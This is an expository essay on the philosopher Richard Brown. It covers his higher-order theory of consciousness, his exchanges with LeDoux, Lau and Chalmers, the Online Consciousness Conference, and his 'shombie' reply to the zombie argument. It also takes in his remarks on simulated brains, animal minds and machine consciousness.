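LeDoux and Brown allow that other animals might be aware of being in danger. But they doubt that these animals have autonoetic awareness, which Tulving thought was unique to humans, and they hold that a state isn't an emotion without it.

Bonn (2017), in a commentary on Alcaro, Carta and Panksepp's paper *The Affective Core of the Self*, objects that this goes too far and is ethically troubling. Bonn prefers the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's view that mammals share basic emotional feelings that arise in circuits below the cortex. Bonn also points out that small children and some people with dementia can't report their experiences accurately, but we don't conclude that they have none. Brown has said he believes animals are conscious, as Bonn notes. His point was that if much cognition is unconscious, we can't be sure from behaviour alone that an animal is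 having an experience. Bonn replies that we can't be sure it isn't having one either.

Bonn is right about that, but LeDoux and Brown don't need to deny it. They claim that animals lack emotions because they think emotion requires a self, which leaves open whether an animal in danger feels something bad. That question surely matters more for ethics. Panksepp's supporters have some evidence on it, since animals will act to prolong or stop stimulation of these circuits. LeDoux and Brown answer that the feelings people report during such stimulation are vague, and may come from a general arousal that the person interprets as fear.

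LeDoux later took a stronger position. In *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's 2023 book, Lundh (2026) reports LeDoux's claim that people need the word "fear" to feel fear specifically, though not to feel aroused. Lundh says this implies that animals and infants can't feel fear. But LeDoux also suggests that all mammals may have vaguer conscious feelings.

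The 2019 paper with Lau suggests that some animals, especially other primates, may have higher-order awareness of what they perceive or remember. It adds that others may have more primitive awareness, for example of their bodies, without higher-order representation. If it feels like something to have that primitive awareness, the second suggestion contradicts the higher-order theory the paper defends.

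### How much thought does consciousness require?

Critics often say that higher-order theories make consciousness too intellectually demanding. If experiencing red requires a thought about one's own mind, a creature would seem to need a concept of mental states to have that experience, and experiencing a detailed scene would seem to require an enormous number of thoughts.

Brown and colleagues reply that the thoughts are much simpler than the critics suppose. They are automatic and usually unconscious, as Rosenthal holds, and don't require a conscious sense of self. Some higher-order theorists think the necessary concepts are innate or undemanding, and others doubt that concepts are needed at all. Comparative concepts, such as "bluer than", might also reduce the number of thoughts needed. These replies show that higher-order states needn't be demanding, but nobody yet knows how much processing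 they actually require.

The paper also distinguishes higher-order theory from global workspace theory. Both hold that sensory representations alone are not enough for consciousness. In global workspace theory, the signal broadcast across the brain is still essentially the same signal about the world, whereas higher-order theory requires a new representation *of* the sensory state.

To test the difference, Brown, Lau and LeDoux suggest studying people who hold abstract shapes in mind for a few seconds. Some have vivid images of the shapes and others don't, but both groups usually remember them well. If the information is globally available in both groups, global availability can't explain why only one group has vivid imagery. A workspace theorist could reply that the vivid imagers broadcast more sensory detail. Brown, Lau and LeDoux doubt that the extra detail explains the difference, but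 accept that such cases don't refute the workspace theory.

They also deny that consciousness is the same as *metacognition*, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. When people rate their confidence in an answer, they are usually aware of making that judgement, whereas the higher-order states in the theory are usually unconscious. Experimenters use confidence ratings to study consciousness partly because metacognition and higher-order states seem to share prefrontal mechanisms. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens Brown's earlier argument from magnetic stimulation, which treated people's certainty as a measure of their higher-order states. Brown and colleagues note that many higher-order theorists think the best evidence of consciousness is people's reports of what they are aware of, not their confidence.

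### Three theories

Brown, Lau and LeDoux agree that the prefrontal cortex has a key role in consciousness, but each has a different theory of what it does. Lau's *perceptual reality monitoring* theory holds that a higher-order mechanism assesses whether a sensory signal reflects something real or is noise. LeDoux's *multistate hierarchical model* gives memory and the self a larger role. This table adapts part of the comparison in their paper.

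| | Brown: HOROR theory | Lau: perceptual reality monitoring | LeDoux: multistate hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the higher-order state represent the first-order content again? | Yes, possibly in a different format | No, it only points to that content | Yes, drawing on many kinds of lower-order state |
| Does it require complex thoughts? | Not clear | No | No, but they can result |
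| Does it involve concepts? | Yes | No | Yes, as schemas |
| What does consciousness do? | Whatever the right higher-order representations turn out to do | Helps people form beliefs that seem justified to them | Supports thoughts, memories and feelings about the world and oneself |

Brown's theory has to allow that first-order and higher-order states can conflict over a colour, and the 2019 paper presents such conflicts as a prediction to test. Lau's theory rules them out because its higher-order state doesn't describe the colour.

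LeDoux developed his model further in his 2023 book. As Lundh describes it, an unconscious model in working memory produces a kind of narrative that guides speech and action and also supplies the content of a second, conscious model. Lundh asks what makes only the second model conscious. It is also unclear how close LeDoux's view is to Brown's. In one passage LeDoux writes that we don't consciously experience the higher-order state itself, which sounds like Rosenthal's view, but in another he describes a "conscious higher-order state", which sounds more like HOROR theory. Brown published "How to Interpret LeDoux's Multistate Hierarchical Theory of Consciousness" in *Cerebral Cortex* in 2024.

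Brown has also written a chapter, "Computational higher-order theories of consciousness", with Steve Fleming, who studies metacognition, and Axel Cleeremans, who holds that the brain learns to redescribe its own states. PhilPeople's *LaGuardia Community College (CUNY) Humanities Department* lists it as forthcoming in a volume on the science of consciousness. A computational theory has to specify what the higher-order system calculates, as the threshold model of inattentional inflation does. That could let researchers predict someone's higher-order states before asking them what they experienced.

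## How has he taken the debate to the public, and what has he said about machines?

Lau gave the keynote talk at a conference that Brown ran on a WordPress site, about a year and a half before the two presented their joint paper in New York. Block, Rosenthal and the philosopher David Chalmers posted commentaries, and Brown's paper on the overflow debate grew out of that session.

### The Online Consciousness Conference

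In *Standing on the Verge*, his introduction to that year's papers, Brown wrote that he founded the conference in 2008 "mostly because no one else would". The Online Philosophy Conference had inspired him, and he told several people that consciousness studies should have something similar. They were enthusiastic, but none seemed to want to start one. In his introduction to *Consciousness Inside and Out*, a later book of conference papers, he adds that two people had run the Online Philosophy Conference, so he figured one person could run a similar one. He calls this reasoning specious but says it happened to work out. He ran the conference mostly without money.

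The conferences ran every February from 2009 to 2013. Speakers posted papers and homemade video or audio recordings, other philosophers and scientists wrote commentaries, and people discussed them in the comments. Philosophy News' *The Online Consciousness Conference* compares this to blogging for a fixed two weeks. Comments then closed, but the talks and discussions normally stayed online.

Rosenthal gave the first keynote, under the theme "Philosophers Facing Phenomenal Consciousness". The 2010 conference was about what experiments can and can't tell us about consciousness. Pete Mandik, who has also written with Brown about conscious thoughts, gave a paper there on an experimental finding about colour. People can tell two similar shades of blue apart when they see them side by side, but not when they see one after the other. Some philosophers conclude that experience is more fine-grained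 than our concepts. Mandik answered that people who see both shades together apply a comparative concept and represent one as lighter than the other, but represent both as the same blue when they see them in turn. Jacob Berger was among the commentators, and he and Brown later used comparative concepts in their own defence of higher-order thoughts.

The third conference turned to neuroscience, with Paul Churchland, Kathleen Akins, Stevan Harnad and Jesse Prinz as invited speakers. Akins discussed people whose eyes have only rods, the cells that don't support colour vision. She argued that the visual system doesn't represent the intensity of light point by point, as a black-and-white image does, so what these people see may be nothing like a black-and-white film.

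Brown noted in *CO5 Program* that Chalmers, Adam Pautz and Susanna Siegel helped him choose the contributed papers for the last conference. The programme in PhilEvents' *5th Online Consciousness Conference* includes Eric Schwitzgebel's "If Materialism is True, The United States is Probably Conscious" and an invited talk by Daniel Dennett.

Brown edited special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and *Consciousness and Cognition* from the first two conferences, and Springer published the book from the third in 2013. For these volumes, authors revised their papers after the online discussion, and Brown then invited new commentaries and, in most cases, a reply from the author.

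### The blog, the podcast and the concerts

Brown was already arguing online before he started the conference. He posted so often on The Brains Blog, which many philosophers share, that an anonymous emailer told him he was being rude and should get his own blog. Brown agreed and launched Philosophy Sucks! in 2007. He also co-edited *Terminator and Philosophy* (2009), a popular book based on the Terminator films.

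His other projects have included a CUNY conference for undergraduates and Qualia Fest, a series of concerts by philosophers and neuroscientists. (Philosophers use "qualia" to mean the felt qualities of experience.) Brown played drums in a death metal band before he went back to college.

He started the podcast *Consciousness Live!* in 2019 and finished its eighth season in March 2026. The guests are mostly researchers, and several work on theories that compete with his. Claire Sergent discussed the global workspace, and Mark Solms discussed his book *The Hidden Spring*. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts talked about COGITATE, a project designed to test global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of unity in a system. Another guest, the filmmaker Cevin Soling, defended solipsism, the view that only one's own mind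 exists.

### From zombies to shombies

One of Brown's better-known ideas came out of the blog. It is a reply to the zombie argument against physicalism, which Chalmers has defended in most detail. A philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience at all. It would talk and behave just as the person does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but has no consciousness in it.
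2. If we can conceive of such a world in the right way, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee the facts about consciousness.
4. Physicalism implies that they do, so physicalism is false.

"In the right way" matters here. The scenario has to be *ideally* conceivable, meaning that even perfect reasoning would find no contradiction in it.

In 3:AM, Brown recalls arguing about this on Philosophy Sucks! with Richard Chappell, then a graduate student at Princeton. What bothered him was that people simply asserted the first step. Perhaps they were really imagining people physically very like us who lacked higher-order awareness, and who were unconscious for that reason. To show his opponents how they sounded to him, he announced that he could conceive of a *shombie*, a physical duplicate of a person that is conscious in just the way we are, although there is nothing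 non-physical about it. His argument copies theirs:

1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours, contains nothing beyond the physical, and has consciousness in it.
2. If we can conceive of such a world in the right way, it is possible.
3. Dualism implies that it is impossible, because on that view consciousness always requires something non-physical.
4. So dualism is false.

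Brown later learned that others had made the same basic argument. Keith Frankish had published "The Anti-Zombie Argument" in 2007, and Brown also credits Katalin Balog, Gualtiero Piccinini and others. He still uses his own word, "shombie", partly because he suspects that he and Frankish are imagining different creatures. Frankish denies that physicalists and dualists can share a neutral notion of consciousness, a view he defended in a paper for the 2010 conference. Brown thinks they can, and that shombies are conscious in exactly that neutral sense. He worries that anti-zombies might have only the thinner kind of consciousness that would satisfy Dennett.

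### Chalmers's objection

Chalmers took the shombie argument to require conceiving that physicalism is *necessarily* true. In S5, a standard modal logic, anything that is possibly necessary is necessary, so physicalism would follow. This resembles the argument that God must exist because a necessary being is at least possible, and it is no more convincing. Brown agrees in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism* that this version is implausible, but says it isn't his. His version requires us only to conceive of one world in which consciousness is physical, without thinking about any others.

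Everything in the shombie world is physical, so a shombie's pain is identical to some physical property. Kripke argued that true identities hold necessarily. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so if pain and that property are the same thing, they couldn't have been two things. Our world has the same microphysics as the shombie world, so it contains that property too. It follows that pain is physical in our world.

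This answers Chalmers's complaint about the form of the argument, but a shombie is still harder to conceive of than it seems. Picturing a conscious person with a body like ours isn't enough, because dualists already believe in such people. We also have to suppose that the person's consciousness is nothing over and above the physics, and Brown says we can do this without knowing how it could be true. A dualist might well answer that nobody has then checked the description for a hidden contradiction. Brown wanted his opponents to see that nobody has checked the description of a zombie either.

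A reader called Manolo tried to break the tie in the comments on Brown's post *The Conceivability of Shombies*. He argued that one white crow is enough to show that some crows are white, but showing that all crows are black requires ruling out every exception. Similarly, he suggested, a zombie world is like the white crow, while a shombie world requires ruling out zombies everywhere. Piccinini replied that, given the modal logic S5, each kind of world rules out the other, so the two cases are exactly parallel. Brown agreed, provided that identities are necessary.

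Brown reports in 3:AM that Chalmers thinks zombies really are conceivable and shombies therefore are not. Brown accepts that at most one of them can be ideally conceivable if conceivability implies possibility, but he finds shombies much easier to conceive of.

### Why Brown would put these arguments aside

Brown drew a general lesson from this stand-off in *Deprioritizing the a Priori Arguments Against Physicalism* (2010), which he first presented at the 2009 online conference. *A priori* arguments rely on reasoning, not observation. He argues that when one person finds zombies conceivable and another finds shombies conceivable, each is mostly revealing a theory of consciousness they already hold, perhaps without realising it. He thinks we can find out which of them is right only by learning more about the brain, and by then we won't need the thought experiment.

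In *The Problem of Zombie Minds*, he explains that he takes the term "deprioritizing" from policing, where the police still recognise a deprioritized matter as legitimate but don't treat it as urgent. He disputes the step from "zombies seem conceivable to me" to "zombies are ideally conceivable". He doesn't deny that conceivability is a guide to possibility, and he complained that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on zombies had presented him as denying it.

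Brown is surely right that this step needs an argument. Philip Goff, though he argued against physicalism at the 2010 conference, had a related worry that we may not be able to conceive of a full physical duplicate of anyone, because we don't know what a completed physics will look like.

The claim that people's intuitions reveal the theories they already hold is less secure. Brown acknowledges that some people find zombies and shombies equally conceivable. Some physicalists also find zombies conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators on his work about artificial intelligence, Chalmers points out that even "apparent archreductionists" such as Ray Kurzweil and Steven Pinker seem to see a gap between physical processes and consciousness. If so, some people who have not accepted dualism share the intuition behind the zombie argument.

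It is also unclear how experiments could settle the matter. One reader of Brown's post objected that no brain scan would decide whether zombies are conceivable. A zombie's scans would be the same as ours. Brown compares the case to water. Perhaps an ideal reasoner could have deduced from the physical facts that water is H2O, but people discovered it through chemistry. He thinks convincing evidence for a higher-order theory would similarly show that shombies, rather than zombies, are conceivable.

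But a dualist can accept all of that evidence and say that a law of nature links higher-order awareness to a non-physical experience. Torin Alter makes this point against Churchland in the book from the 2011 conference, noting that dualists expect to find regular connections between brain and experience. Churchland argues that physicalism explains more. Brown's introduction to the book suggests one way to read this, which is that we can understand how pain makes people wince if pain is itself a kind of brain activity. That seems a better reason to prefer physicalism than any experiment on its own, and it is close to Brown's own argument from causal closure. He grants that closure could turn out to be false and that some interpretations of quantum mechanics leave room for dualism, so he doesn't think reasoning alone can rule out dualism either.

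### Simulated brains

Brown's interest in zombies also led him to write about computers. "Zombies and Simulation" (2012) is his commentary on Chalmers's paper about the *singularity*, a rapid rise in intelligence as each generation of intelligent systems designs a better one. Chalmers had suggested that people might keep up by *uploading*, or transferring their minds to a computer. Whether they would still be conscious depends on what consciousness requires. Chalmers thinks it requires only the right functional organisation, whatever the system is made of. If he is right, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious, much as a simulation of a computer is a computer.

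Brown considers what follows if Chalmers is wrong and consciousness depends on biology. In that case, even a perfect simulation of a conscious person would have no experience. Brown argues that if the simulation covered a whole world and reproduced our physics exactly, the simulated person would be a zombie, a physical duplicate of the original without consciousness. Zombies would then be possible even though consciousness was biological and therefore physical. So anyone who thinks consciousness is biological can admit zombies are conceivable without giving up physicalism.

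Brown concludes that zombies would be irrelevant to the dispute about physicalism if a simulated brain were unconscious. He doesn't claim that it would be unconscious.

Chalmers objects that a simulation is not a physical duplicate. A simulated brain is made of silicon instead of neurons, so it duplicates only what the original does. To simulated people, their brains would seem to have the same structure as ours seem to us to have, but that doesn't make them physical duplicates. He compares this to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't water because it is chemically different.

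The objection seems right if "physical duplicate" means something made of the same stuff. But Chalmers concedes that the simulated person would fit our physical description in one sense, as the liquid on Twin Earth fits our everyday description of water. He also says that if biology makes the difference, then consciousness depends on the underlying nature of physical things and not just on what they do. He likens this to *Russellian monism*, the view that consciousness depends on what things are in themselves, which physics leaves out because it describes only how they behave. Brown discusses much the same view in 3:AM under another name and calls it extremely interesting, but he doesn't adopt it.

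Brown and Chalmers agree about another case. Chalmers once imagined creatures whose bodies live in a simulated world while separate processes, outside that world's physics, do their thinking. If the creatures opened their heads, they would find no brain controlling their behaviour, and they would reasonably become dualists. Brown pointed out that this could all be true of zombies. Chalmers accepts the point and calls the result "process dualism", which needn't involve consciousness.

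Brown had already written about the singularity on The Brains Blog, in *The Singularity and Simulation*, after hearing Chalmers speak at the Graduate Center. He found the argument very persuasive for anyone who believes that artificial intelligence is possible. He also wondered whether it gave us evidence that we aren't living in a simulation. If we were, we would be the artificial intelligence, and by the argument we should have produced something smarter within years. Chalmers answered that those years might be measured in the simulators' time, which could pass very differently from ours. Brown conceded that we still can't be sure.

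### Robots, animals and who matters

In their 2019 paper, Brown, Lau and LeDoux remark that testing robots for consciousness raises the same difficulties as testing animals and infants. Much of the evidence about consciousness comes from adults telling experimenters what they saw or felt, which animals and infants can't do. A robot might produce the right words, but we would still need a reason to think it was reporting an experience.

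Brown's remarks in 3:AM also leave open whether a machine could be conscious. He says that people are "not computers that merely process information in the dark", which contrasts us with ordinary computers but doesn't imply that no computer could have experiences. He also says that he would be conscious even if he were living in a computer simulation, which he considers a real possibility. This doesn't commit him to the view that software can be conscious, because he mentions the Matrix in the same discussion, and the people in that film have biological brains. In 2015–16 his faculty seminar was on transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits.

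His clearest moral views are about animals. Sentientism's short profile, *Richard Brown*, describes him as vegan, with a naturalistic worldview, and 3:AM's introduction credits him with showing what is wrong with eating meat. He has also appeared on the Sentientism podcast, which discusses what is real and who matters, and has had its host as a guest on his own. He says in 3:AM that a bat is surely conscious. He does not take a settled position in these remarks on whether language models are conscious, or on what we would owe to a machine that was.
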